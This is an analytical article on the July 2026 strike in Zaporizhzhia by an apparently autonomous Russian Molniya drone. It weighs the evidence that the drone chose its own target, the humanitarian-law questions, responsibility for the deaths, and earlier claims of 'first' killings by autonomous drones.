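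The list of target types is the only strong evidence against the explanation that the drone flew to preset coordinates. If it only had to reach a point on a map, its developers had no reason to train it to recognize propane tanks.

The evidence fits almost as well with a person having chosen the target before launch. That person could have taken an aerial photograph of a particular tank or building and stored it on the drone. Near the destination, the software would look for the part of the camera's view that best matched the photograph. From the outside, this drone would look and behave like one that selects its own target, but it would probably not be an autonomous weapon under the definitions used by the Red Cross and the Pentagon, because a person had picked the object.

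Some wording in the accounts suggests this. dev.ua says that the code contained "target templates", and a template in image processing is often a stored picture of this kind. In September, Lenta.ru quoted Beskrestnov as saying that Russian forces load Molniyas with the parameters of the targets they want, namely certain buildings and vehicles. "Certain buildings" could mean types of building or individual buildings.

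The other reported targets also raise doubt that the drone chose its own target. DroneXL reports that local air defense officials told the Times the autonomous tests had concentrated on gas station pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. A propane tank has a recognizable shape, but a recruitment office looks like any other office from the air, so software could hardly learn to recognize recruitment offices as a category. To attack them, Russian crews more likely relied on coordinates or a stored picture of the building, and they could have used the same method at the gas station.

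On balance, recognition by category still explains the gas station strike better. Tom's Hardware writes of the "object classes" that the drone had learned to attack, and Meduza and Tu.no similarly refer to kinds of target. Beskrestnov has said that these drones usually run YOLOv5, a program that recognizes categories. But the outlets were paraphrasing the Times, which was relaying what investigators said about the code, so a single word such as "template" or "class" is weak evidence of how the software worked.

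### Were the propane tanks the target?

Investigators say they found from the code that the drone's software had been trained to recognize propane tanks. The claim that the drone was heading for propane tanks on 6 July is an inference, and ZN.UA and DroneXL both qualify it with the words "most likely".

The inference is reasonable if the station had such tanks and the software knew few other objects there. But officials also listed pumps among the targets, and a pump would have been in reach. An attack on a gas station is weak evidence by itself that the drone chose its own target, because Russian drones were hitting so many stations. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, told CNN that the drones had hit stations in the city 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, DroneXL reports. Drones with human pilots may well have made most of those attacks.

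The drone may not have selected a target. It hit the apartment building on its way in, and it could still have been navigating toward the station at that moment, with the tanks out of view. In that case, people chose the station, and the drone crashed while flying itself there, before its recognition software had any targets to choose between. The officials' account implies that the drone had already chosen a target, but they have not said how they know. If the drone's computer survived, its log could show whether the drone had done so.

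### Why booby-trap a drone and leave its data readable?

According to Euromaidan Press, an autonomous Molniya that Ukraine intercepted had a separate circuit that detonates when someone opens the top cover, to destroy the drone before anyone can study it. That seems at odds with a computer whose files investigators could simply read.

The two are compatible, however, because developers who expected the explosive to protect the computer may not have bothered to encrypt it. Encryption is also awkward on a drone, since nobody is on board to enter a password at startup. The drone must carry its own key, which the developers have to hide in the hardware. A team that is changing its software between test flights might well skip this step.

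The trap also works only if the circuit survives the crash and someone opens the cover. A technician who suspects a trap can avoid the cover by cutting into the plywood body elsewhere. Someone presumably found the circuit without setting it off, since Beskrestnov was able to describe it. The drones that came down in the city on 6 July may not all have had one, because he was describing a different drone that had been intercepted.

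The module's files were not encrypted, and anyone who can read such files can usually change them too. There is no sign that Ukrainian officials did so, and reports of these drones had been circulating for weeks before the Times published. But a copy of the data alone would not convince a skeptic. An outside laboratory would need the module itself and a record of where it was found and who had handled it since.

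### What is missing from the public record

No such examination appears to have taken place. Nvidia's identification of the board answered only the question TechRadar raised in July about the chip. As far as is known, Ukraine has not published the code, the list of targets or the terrain images.

Ukraine may have good reasons for not publishing the code. Engineers could use it to find ways of fooling the drone, and if it were published, Russia would learn which weaknesses Ukraine had found. Ukraine could still show the material privately to a foreign government or a university laboratory and let them report whether it matches the description.

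No Russian official seems to have publicly answered the findings. The closest to an official account is the Defense Ministry's brief statement about target tracking on the Molniya-2, which www1.ru reported in May, before the strike. Lenta.ru relayed Beskrestnov's description of the "smart" Molniyas on 4 September without a denial or confirmation from Moscow. This silence is weak evidence either way, since the ministry would have little to gain from discussing an experimental weapon that had killed civilians.

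### How much to believe

Russia was almost certainly flying Molniyas with Jetson Orin computers at Zaporizhzhia. Reporters photographed the boards and Nvidia recognized them. It is nearly as certain that some of these drones flew without a pilot, because intact wreckage, radio silence and warnings from before the strike all support this.

There is perhaps a 90% chance that the software could recognize types of target. The evidence comes from investigators whose work nobody outside Ukraine has checked, but they have described specific findings that an outside examination could disprove. If they are right, there is also about a 90% chance that the fatal drone carried the same software, because it reportedly flew in a group of silent drones in a city where Russia was testing this system.

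For the drone to have selected its own target on 6 July, as reported in headlines, the software must also have been on and have settled on an object before the crash. If the chance of that is about 80%, the chance that all three things are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or roughly 65%. These percentages are rough judgments, and someone who trusts the Ukrainian investigators more could reasonably arrive at 80% overall. The more specific claim that the drone was heading for the propane tanks is less certain, with a chance perhaps not much better than even.

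## If people chose the gas station, what did the machine decide?

Even if the Ukrainian investigators are right about everything, software made only one of the main decisions that led to the three deaths. People made most of the others before the drone took off.

| Decision | Who or what made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| To attack gas stations | Russian commanders | The Defense Ministry claimed some of the strikes |
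| Which kinds of object the software would look for | Its developers, probably on military instructions | The investigators' reading of the code |
| Which station | An operator | Ukrainian officials' account |
| When to launch | The launch crew or its commander | Inference, since no account suggests otherwise |
| Which object at the station | The software | Ukrainian officials' account |
| Whether to break off | Nobody, unless the software had a rule for it | Inference from the missing radio link |

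The decision to attack gas stations is the best documented. Russian forces had struck them every day since 17 June, according to Meduza's *Russia is striking Ukrainian gas stations daily* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Российские удары разрушили более 300 украинских АЗС за полгода* (2026) reported that by October they had destroyed more than 300 in six months. There is less evidence that people chose this particular station. Ukrainian officials and experts say that operators directed the drone there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), but they haven't explained how they know.

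People also chose what the software would look for. Two months before the strike, Kharkiv's mayor, Ihor Terekhov, said Russia was using V2Us it had programmed specifically to attack gas stations in his city. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately strikes gas stations in Ukraine's Kharkiv, mayor says* (2026) reports 15 strikes on 11 stations there in one week. Terekhov may have meant that the software recognized station equipment, or only that crews had entered the stations' coordinates.

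That left the software to choose an object within one small site. Choosing between two propane tanks that stand side by side would hardly change who was in danger. But local officials also listed pumps among the targets, and people stand at pumps, so the choice between a pump and a tank at the far edge of the lot could determine whether a particular driver lived.

Nobody seems to have been able to call off the attack once the drone was in the air. Only its software could have stopped it, and only if the developers had included a rule for doing so, such as crashing in an empty lot if the drone found nothing it recognized. No account mentions such a rule.

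### Autonomous weapon or programmed munition?

If the drone worked as reported, it was an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's definition, because it attacked whichever object matched a general profile, "propane tank". It probably wasn't one if its software instead stored a picture of a particular tank.

The American definition is harder to apply. It depends mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not the weapon's sophistication (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the Nvidia computer doesn't settle whether the drone meets it. The U.S. Department of Defense counts some "fire and forget" munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous. Crews must use them in a way that maximizes the chance that their sensors detect only targets an operator has selected.

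A Russian operator could claim to have done this by having the drone start its search only at the station. Selecting "propane tanks" would be too broad, because the directive excludes general classes of target, but "the two propane tanks at this station" might be specific enough.

The classification then depends on how large an area the software searched, which nobody has published. If it searched only the station, an American lawyer could reasonably call the drone semi-autonomous. If it began searching several blocks earlier, a tank in somebody's yard could have triggered the attack, and the drone was autonomous.

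Most news coverage used the stronger label. Meduza called the drone "fully autonomous" in a headline, and Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, described it similarly. There is a good case for this label, since no person saw the object before the drone attacked and nobody could intervene. The same drone could also search a whole district if a planner entered a larger area.

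The opposing view is that the drone was a preprogrammed weapon with a seeker. People had chosen the place and the kind of object, and the software may only have corrected the drone's course at the end of the flight. Vadym Kushnikov, one of the Ukrainian experts in the Times report, himself called the drone a preprogrammed tool.

Both descriptions can be true of the same drone. "Autonomous in its final choice of target" is more accurate than "fully autonomous", which suggests that a machine decided to attack a gas station.

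### Comparison with older weapons

Cruise missiles have compared camera images with stored pictures for decades. The American Tomahawk can correct its course this way, but planners choose its aim point before launch. The British-French Storm Shadow compares the target itself with a stored image as it approaches. Its makers designed it to fly to a preselected crash point if it can't find a match and the risk to civilians is high. If the Molniya carried a picture of one particular tank, it was in effect a very cheap cruise missile, though it may not have had a crash point.

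The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, has more freedom to search for targets than the Molniya reportedly had. It circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives at a transmitter whose position its crew may not have known. Just Security's essay on the Pentagon's definitions calls it arguably autonomous. Yet the Harpy is probably less dangerous to civilians, because it seeks air-defense radars, which are military equipment, whereas a propane tank in a city almost always belongs to civilians.

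Last-mile guidance leaves less to the software than the Harpy does, because a pilot has already picked the target. According to Meduza, last-mile guidance was the only way either army had used machine vision at scale until now. A pilot at the gas station would have seen the cars and could have seen people, but this would have protected them only if the pilot was willing to spare them.

### Could a city gas station be a lawful target?

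The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds both Russia and Ukraine. They apply whether a pilot, a set of coordinates or a neural network guides the weapon. Article 48 requires warring parties to distinguish civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against the latter.

Under Article 52(2), a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A gas station is civilian by nature, but it can become a military objective through its use if an army refuels there.

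Ukrainians disagree about whether their army uses civilian gas stations. Serhii Beskrestnov said the stations have no connection to military fuel supplies, and Euromaidan Press carried a similar claim that the army gets its fuel through separate channels. *Russia's new target* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, told CNN the stations had no military significance, but it also describes stations as places where soldiers stop alongside evacuees and truck drivers.

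The defense expert Viktor Kevliuk went further in The Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026). He said that Ukrainian troops rely "heavily" on commercial stations behind the front for light vehicles and generators, because military depots can't supply all the fuel they need. He also said the strikes significantly complicate operations near the front. His account is more convincing than the denials because it goes against Ukraine's interest in presenting the stations as purely civilian. Kevliuk still thinks that Russia is mainly trying to hurt civilians.

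A station in Zaporizhzhia could therefore qualify as a military objective, especially since the front is only about 14 km away. But Russia would need information about that particular station, because soldiers sometimes buying gasoline does not make every gas station a military objective. Article 52(3) requires an attacker to presume civilian use when in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, and Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target.

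Russia has publicly justified the strikes in general terms. The Defense Ministry said they were meant to disrupt military logistics, and by 1 July it had announced hits on at least 25 stations and several fuel tankers, according to Sputnik's *Russia Starves Ukrainian Army of Fuel With New Tactic* (2026). The ministry does not appear to have published anything about military use of the station in Zaporizhzhia. Rybar, a Telegram channel close to the ministry, said the campaign was meant to cause a fuel crisis in major frontline cities. Such a crisis would hamper the army too, but keeping civilians such as nurses and bus drivers off the road is not a military advantage.

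Propane tanks are also an odd target for anyone trying to cut off an army's fuel. Serhii Kuiun, who heads a Ukrainian fuel-market consultancy, told the Kyiv Independent that stations keep their fuel underground. Owners can usually reopen after replacing the pumps and other surface equipment for about $20,000 to $30,000. The liquefied gas in the above-ground tanks mostly powers civilian cars. Blowing up a tank could start a large fire and close the station for a while, but would probably leave most of the diesel and gasoline intact.

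In June, Russia's Defense Ministry described an attack on Ukrainian fuel and energy sites as "retaliatory", according to Sputnik's *Russia's Payback Strikes Cripple Ukraine's Power Hubs Used by Troops* (2026). Beskrestnov also saw the gas station campaign as revenge for Ukrainian attacks on Russian logistics. Articles 51(6) and 52(1) prohibit reprisals against civilians and civilian objects, so revenge can't justify hitting a station that isn't a military objective. The ministry also said the June targets served Ukraine's armed forces, a separate claim that would have to be true of each site.

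The same test applies to Ukraine. Russian media reported that Ukrainian forces struck 19 gas stations in Russia's Belgorod region over five days in late July. Ivan Stupak, a former Ukrainian security officer, defended these attacks by saying that Russian troops fuel cars, buggies and generators at the stations before attacking in the Kharkiv region. This is a better argument than revenge, but it also needs evidence for each station.

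Humanitarian law permits attacks on civilian facilities that have become military objectives, and some incidental harm to civilians, within limits. It therefore prohibits less than the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested in July, when he called all strikes involving civilians or civilian infrastructure "a clear violation" of the law (UN News, 2026).

### Proportionality and precautions

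If the station was a military objective, Article 51(5)(b) still prohibited the attack if the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test concerns what the planner could expect beforehand, so three deaths don't prove a violation by themselves. Kharchenko counted 54 strikes on the city's gas stations in July, which killed four people and injured 29, or roughly one death for every 13 or 14 strikes and one injury for every two. A planner on 6 July did not have these figures, but they give a sense of the risk.

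Some lawyers might accept that level of expected harm if an army unit depended on the station for fuel, but it would be hard to justify if soldiers only stopped there occasionally. An attack aimed at a full propane tank while customers were filling their cars would also be more dangerous than the average strike.

The Molniya's small warhead counts slightly in Russia's favor. A UN human rights statement on ReliefWeb warns that explosive weapons with wide-area effects are likely to be indiscriminate in populated areas. That concern applies more to the 200 kg Geran that hit a station in Pyriatyn on 3 July than to the Molniya, which carries a few kilograms of explosives. According to RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* (2026), Russia used Geran-2s to destroy more than 150 stations in three months.

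Article 51(4) prohibits attacks with weapons that their users can't direct at a specific military objective, even if the warhead is small. One crash into a building doesn't show that the autonomous Molniya is such a weapon, since missiles also malfunction. But if crews knew that its navigation was still unreliable, flying it into a city was reckless. Article 36 also requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. There is no public record that Russia did this for the drone.

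Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions when they choose weapons and tactics. The launch time matters because the crew could have attacked at night, when fewer people buy fuel. Attacking at night reduces the danger but does not remove it. Russia killed a woman when it hit five stations in the Dnipropetrovsk region in the early hours of 1 July.

Article 57(2)(b) obliges an attacker to call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target isn't military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The rule doesn't outlaw a weapon just because its crew can't recall it. Artillery shells can't be recalled either, but they usually land within a minute or two. Even at its top speed of 80 km/h, a Molniya needs more than ten minutes to fly from the front to Zaporizhzhia, and drivers come and go at a gas station in that time. Russia also had piloted Molniyas, although jamming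 might have made them unusable.

On the public evidence, the attack was probably unlawful before the drone took off. If Russian planners had no specific reason to think the station served the army, Article 52 prohibited them from attacking it with any weapon. The lack of any way to call off the drone would matter much more if they had good evidence of military use. No court has ruled on the strike, and Russia could still produce such evidence.

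### Is anyone responsible for what the software chose?

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known argument for a gap in responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a weapon chooses targets in ways its programmers could not predict and its commander could not control. Blaming either for a wrongful killing seems unfair, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

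The opposing view focuses on the people who launch an autonomous drone and treats the launch as a human act, like firing a rocket. Under the laws of war, as Human Rights Watch (2022) summarizes them, anyone who orders or deliberately commits an attack on civilians is responsible for a war crime, as is anyone who aids and abets one. Commanders are also liable if they knew or had reason to know of such crimes and did not try to stop them or punish those responsible.

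Western military policies also assign responsibility to people. NATO's principles for the use of AI include the phrase "clear human responsibility shall apply", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires those who authorize, direct or operate them to follow the law of war. The White House memorandum of June 2026 places accountability at every level of command, according to Bondar and Mande's CSIS paper. None of these policies binds Russia, and a policy that assigns responsibility doesn't guarantee that a court could establish guilt.

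The responsibility gap in Zaporizhzhia is small. If the station was civilian and the planner knew it, the planner intended an attack on a civilian object, and the software carried out that plan as well as it could. Which tank or pump the drone was heading for does not affect the planner's guilt. The developers are easier to hold responsible than Sparrow's argument assumes, because training software to find propane tanks makes attacks on them predictable. If they knew that crews would use the software against civilian stations, a prosecutor could accuse them of aiding those attacks.

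The crash into the building doesn't create a gap in responsibility either, because people who deliberately fire at an unlawful target can't excuse the resulting deaths by saying they missed. It would be harder to prove that they intended to kill people, rather than only to destroy the station. But anyone who sends explosives to a working gas station in daylight can expect people to be there.

Sparrow's argument would be much stronger if the same drone had set out for an army fuel depot and attacked a gas station along the way. The planner would have chosen a lawful target, and the developers might honestly have expected the software to ignore everything outside the depot. Article 85(3) makes certain attacks on civilians grave breaches only if the attacker acts willfully. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted a similar requirement to include recklessness but not negligence.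 So a crew that had seen the drone pick wrong targets in tests might be guilty, but one with good reason to trust it probably wouldn't be, even though civilians had died.

Just Security's essay raises a similar problem about a drone swarm that hunts for scattered tanks. According to the essay, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility if the swarm broke the laws of war. This is partly because command responsibility, under Article 86(2), covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. In Zaporizhzhia, a prosecutor wouldn't need that doctrine to charge the people who ordered the strike, because giving the order can itself be a crime.

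A state can be liable even when nobody is criminally guilty. Article 91 makes a party to the conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and requires it, where appropriate, to pay compensation for violations. The families could have a legal claim against Russia even if no court identified the crew, although collecting the money could be difficult.

Identifying the people is the bigger practical problem. Preliminary assessments that name the Varyag brigade don't connect it to this strike, and nobody has publicly named the planner, the crew or the developers. The search is harder when a drone has no radio link, because investigators can't trace a pilot's signal or intercept a conversation during the attack. But the drone's computer may preserve the route and destination someone entered before launch. If investigators recovered those files from this drone, they could have better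 evidence of the planner's intent than a piloted drone would have left.

### Can recognition software spare civilians?

Some researchers argue that machines could eventually fight more lawfully than people. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made an early and influential case for this in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Soldiers often shoot too soon because they are afraid of dying. A robot has no need to protect itself, so its designers can have it hold fire until it is more certain. It doesn't panic or want revenge, and it could combine information from more sensors than a soldier can follow. Arkin proposed adding an "ethical governor", software that checks each intended attack against the laws of war and blocks those that break them. He expected such robots to do better than soldiers, though not perfectly.

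The Red Cross replies that the law's duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Before launch, they must judge whether the specific target is military and how much harm the attack may do, and a weapon that recognizes objects more accurately in flight doesn't help them do that. The organization therefore wants to ban the least predictable of these weapons and those that target people, and to strictly limit where armies may use the rest and what they may target.

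The gas station strike is weak evidence against Arkin. His argument depends on designers who want a weapon to comply with the law and who build in a mechanism that can block an attack. Investigators have described a list of targets for the Molniya but no such mechanism. The strike shows that target recognition serves the intentions of the people using it. Software that reliably distinguishes a propane tank from a shed helps an army spare civilians only if propane tanks are lawful targets.

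The Red Cross's worry fits the facts better. Someone approved the attack without seeing who would be at the station when the drone arrived, and after launch nobody could respond to what its camera showed. But it isn't clear that a human pilot would have saved anyone. Mykhailo Tsypliakov, a policeman, told CNN that he had run to help at a burning gas station when a second drone came down and wounded him. If a pilot was steering that drone, human control did not protect the rescuers.

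To find out which kind of drone kills fewer civilians, researchers would have to compare many attacks on similar targets. Zaporizhzhia's figures aren't enough for that comparison. Kharchenko counted four deaths in 54 strikes, and three of them were probably from the autonomous drone strike of 6 July. But nobody has said how many of the other 53 strikes also used autonomous drones, and a single explosion beside a busy forecourt can account for most of the deaths in such a small total.

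## Was this the first killing by an autonomous drone?

According to The Insider, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that nobody had documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system before the gas station strike. Her claim doesn't cover drones from other countries, attacks that killed only soldiers, or deaths that nobody has traced to such a drone. She also didn't claim that the software had targeted people. Investigators think it was searching for propane tanks, and the three victims died because the drone crashed on the way.

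The Zaporizhzhia attack was probably not the first killing by an autonomous drone, although some news coverage said it was. A Ukrainian manufacturer says that his drones killed Russian soldiers without human direction in 2024, and drones that home in on radar by themselves have existed for decades.

### How the claim grew

Some outlets stayed close to Bondar's wording. The headline of *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026), from the Israeli news site Walla, said that an autonomous Russian drone had killed civilians in Ukraine for the first time in the war. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) instead reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That claim is much bolder because it covers soldiers as well as civilians, and Russia had been flying V2Us over Ukraine for well over a year.

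CNN Brasil's subheading also didn't limit the claim to Russia. It described the strike as the first case in which equipment operated by artificial intelligence had killed people, which would cover every army and every war. The article's own claim was more cautious than Bondar's, describing the strike as one of the first documented cases of civilians killed by a Russian drone of this kind.

In *The AI drone that killed on its own*, written for the Canadian peace group PeaceQuest, Staples (2026) did not limit his claim to deadly strikes. He wrote that the strike appeared to be the war's first documented example of a fully autonomous weapon selecting a target by itself. Bondar would probably disagree, since her study had already concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

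The media had also announced a first killing twice before. The headline of an NPR story carried by Connecticut Public (2021) suggested that one had happened in Libya, and in June 2026 several outlets reported one near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut.

### Libya, 2020

The drone in the Libyan case was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. In the spring of 2020 the Government of National Accord, which Turkey supported, drove General Khalifa Haftar's forces away from Tripoli. A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, described the fighting in a 548-page report. The debate about the Kargu-2 is based mostly on two sentences in that report.

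According to the first of them, Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems", a category in which the Panel put the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack. According to the second, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

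The Panel did not state in either sentence that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone by itself. It listed several weapons without attributing any strike to a particular one, and a drone that can attack without a data connection may still have had one. Later accounts were less precise. For example, UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, retold the passage as Kargu-2s striking a column of retreating soldiers.

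The Kargu-2 may well have been capable of such an attack. Its manufacturer, STM, advertised onboard machine learning that could respond to vehicles and people. The law professor Hitoshi Nasu describes the drone as designed to select and engage human targets in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021).

After the UN report attracted attention, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). EurAsian Times reports that STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, said an operator had to press a button. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes a Turkish official, Demir, who also denied an autonomous attack but conceded that Turkey had the technology to add the capability. Neither man was neutral, and Guleryuz contradicted his own company's advertising.

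But the Panel had little evidence that the drones were flying autonomously. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French analysis, points out that the experts worked mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic, relying on witnesses and social media. It argues that they could hardly have known the drones were autonomous without intercepted radio signals. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic. Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher who helped bring the passage to public attention, thought the report "heavily implies" autonomous use, but he said that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not somebody is controlling it.

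The evidence of deaths is even weaker. An NPR report archived by the AI Incident Database notes that the Panel did not explicitly say that the autonomous weapons killed anyone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said the experts implied that the weapons probably had. Kallenborn wrote that, if anyone had died, it was likely the "first known case" of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing someone.

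*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints a widely read article from The Verge that says Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the drone attacks. This seemed to be evidence of deaths, but in the UN report those words refer to Pantsir air-defense systems. Crews may have died with their vehicles, but the Panel attributed the Pantsir losses to a combination of ordinary combat drones and autonomous weapons. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer quoted in the same article, pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were also in use, which makes it harder to attribute any death to one weapon.

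The UN report is therefore decent evidence that a drone potentially capable of attacking autonomously reached Libya, but weak evidence that the drone attacked without a pilot. The report does not identify anyone the drone killed.

### The test near Bakhmut, 2024

The claim about Bakhmut comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer with direct knowledge of the drones, who spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. The magazine published the claim on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

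He said that about two years earlier Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters toward Russian positions near Bakhmut and neighboring Chasiv Yar. According to dev.ua, the drones had instructions to fly 3 to 5 km, which took about ten minutes, and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying "Everything it sees will be killed." People had chosen the area, as they reportedly chose the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. But these drones were looking for soldiers as well as equipment, so if his account is right, software selected people to kill.

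Kokhanovskyy should know what his own drones could do, and no Libyan or Russian commander has made a comparable admission. But a successful test would also help him sell the technology and argue for looser rules. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Still, if he had invented the success, he would probably have claimed more than a couple of soldiers and a truck for ten drones.

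Nobody saw the attack, because the drones had no video feed or other communication link, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". On a heavily contested front, artillery, a mine or a piloted drone could have killed the same men before the ten drones arrived, or afterwards, before anyone checked. Pictures of the area from just before the launch would help rule that out, but none of the accounts mentions any. The accounts also differ slightly on the toll, which Small Wars Journal gives as two soldiers and dev.ua as several.

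The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University, doubts that it ever will, because Ukraine officially does not field such weapons. He called the test the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat, "if confirmed". Two other reports treated it as confirmed, although the only confirmation was Kokhanovskyy's interview. Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* announced the first confirmed death from a fully autonomous robot weapon, and the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, also called it the first confirmed instance.

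The test probably took place much as he described it, and it is more likely than not that at least one of the ten drones killed somebody. That makes the broad headlines about Zaporizhzhia doubtful, but it doesn't affect Bondar's claim, since the drones were Ukrainian and anyone they killed was a soldier.

### Kharkiv and Crimea

The V2U attacks on gas stations around Kharkiv are closer to what happened in Zaporizhzhia. On 1 May 2026, Russian drones hit five stations in Kharkiv and the nearby town of Chuhuiv. Hromadske reported that one employee, a 37-year-old man, was wounded and another, a 56-year-old man, had an acute stress reaction. Regional prosecutors cited in Ukrinform's *Strikes on gas stations in Kharkiv and Chuhuiv* believed, based on preliminary data, that the drones were V2Us equipped with artificial intelligence.

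Four more stations came under attack the next day, according to Gwara Media (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Kharkiv hit again* (2026) mentions injuries that day too, but a Shahed also struck the city, so it is unclear which drone caused them. None of these reports mentions a death.

The evidence that these drones chose their own targets is weaker than in Zaporizhzhia. Recent V2Us had no link to a pilot, but a planner could have entered each station's coordinates. Gwara Media reports that some of the drones fell near the stations without exploding. If investigators recovered their computers, the files might show whether the software was trained to recognize anything at a gas station. If it was, the employee wounded in Kharkiv would be a civilian casualty of a drone that chose its own target, about nine weeks before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

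V2Us may also have killed people elsewhere. According to The Insider, no one had reported deaths from Russia's earlier tests of drones that pick their own targets. But local officials who count the dead after an attack often don't know what kind of drone was used, let alone what software it carried. The attack by seven V2Us in May 2025 is an obvious case to check, though investigators would first have to establish that no pilot was controlling the drones.

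Ukraine has also been testing drones that select targets independently in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, according to former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov (not Ivan Fedorov, the governor of Zaporizhzhia), as cited by Meduza. As a former minister he was well placed to know, but Meduza gives no dates, drone types or targets.

Nobody has reported deaths from the Crimean tests, but that is only weak evidence that there were none. Russia controls the territory, so Ukrainian investigators can't visit the sites, and Russian officials may not know, or may not say, that a particular drone had no pilot.

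### Older weapons that pick their own targets

A land mine explodes when anyone steps on it or drives over it. Magnetic sea mines, which both sides used in the Second World War, react to the steel hull of a passing ship. In each case a person chooses where to put the weapon, and a sensor later triggers it. Such weapons are autonomous under the Red Cross's definition, so autonomous weapons were killing people long before drones had computers.

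A claim about drones can exclude mines because they don't fly, but the radar-seeking Harpy is harder to exclude. It can circle for up to nine hours, according to The Verge's article. Its manufacturer calls it "an autonomous weapon for all weather". Radar crews often work in or beside the vehicles it attacks, so a Harpy could have killed someone years before the Kargu-2 existed. The UN Panel listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Government of National Accord in Libya, and identified it on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before it identified a Kargu-2. Even if the first killing by an autonomous drone happened in Libya, the Kargu-2 may not have been responsible.

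People who call a recent drone the "first" usually specify that it used artificial intelligence, as Kallenborn did. It makes sense to treat such drones separately because, as he pointed out, image-recognition software could mistake a child walking down the street for a soldier, but a child doesn't carry a high-powered radar in a backpack. But McDonald says that the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has shifted over the decades, so a future writer may regard the Molniya's object recognition as no more intelligent than a Harpy's radar receiver.

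Nasu considers the search for a first victim misguided. He argues that many munitions already strike people without human supervision at the moment of attack, and that it matters more whether an army can use a given weapon lawfully. He is right that the date of the first killing doesn't determine whether a weapon is legal. But wrongly calling the July 2026 killings the first can mislead people about how new autonomous drones are and lead them to look for the drones' effects in the wrong years.

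### What the strike was the first case of

The table leaves out mines and covers only drones.

| Candidate | Evidence that the drone chose its target | Evidence of deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, from the early 1990s | Strong, because it works this way by design | Plausible, but no specific case in these accounts | Rešlová |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Weak: a UN description without published flight data or intercepts | No identified victim | UN Panel of Experts on Libya |
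| Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 | Moderate: the manufacturer's own account | About two soldiers, whom pilots found later; no video of the attack | Tom's Hardware |
| V2Us around Kharkiv, May 2026 | Moderate to weak: preliminary official findings | None reported, but at least one man wounded | Hromadske, Ukrinform |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, by August 2026 | Moderate: a former minister's statement | None reported | Meduza |
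| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Fairly strong: wreckage and code, which only Ukrainian experts are known to have examined | Three named civilians | The Insider |

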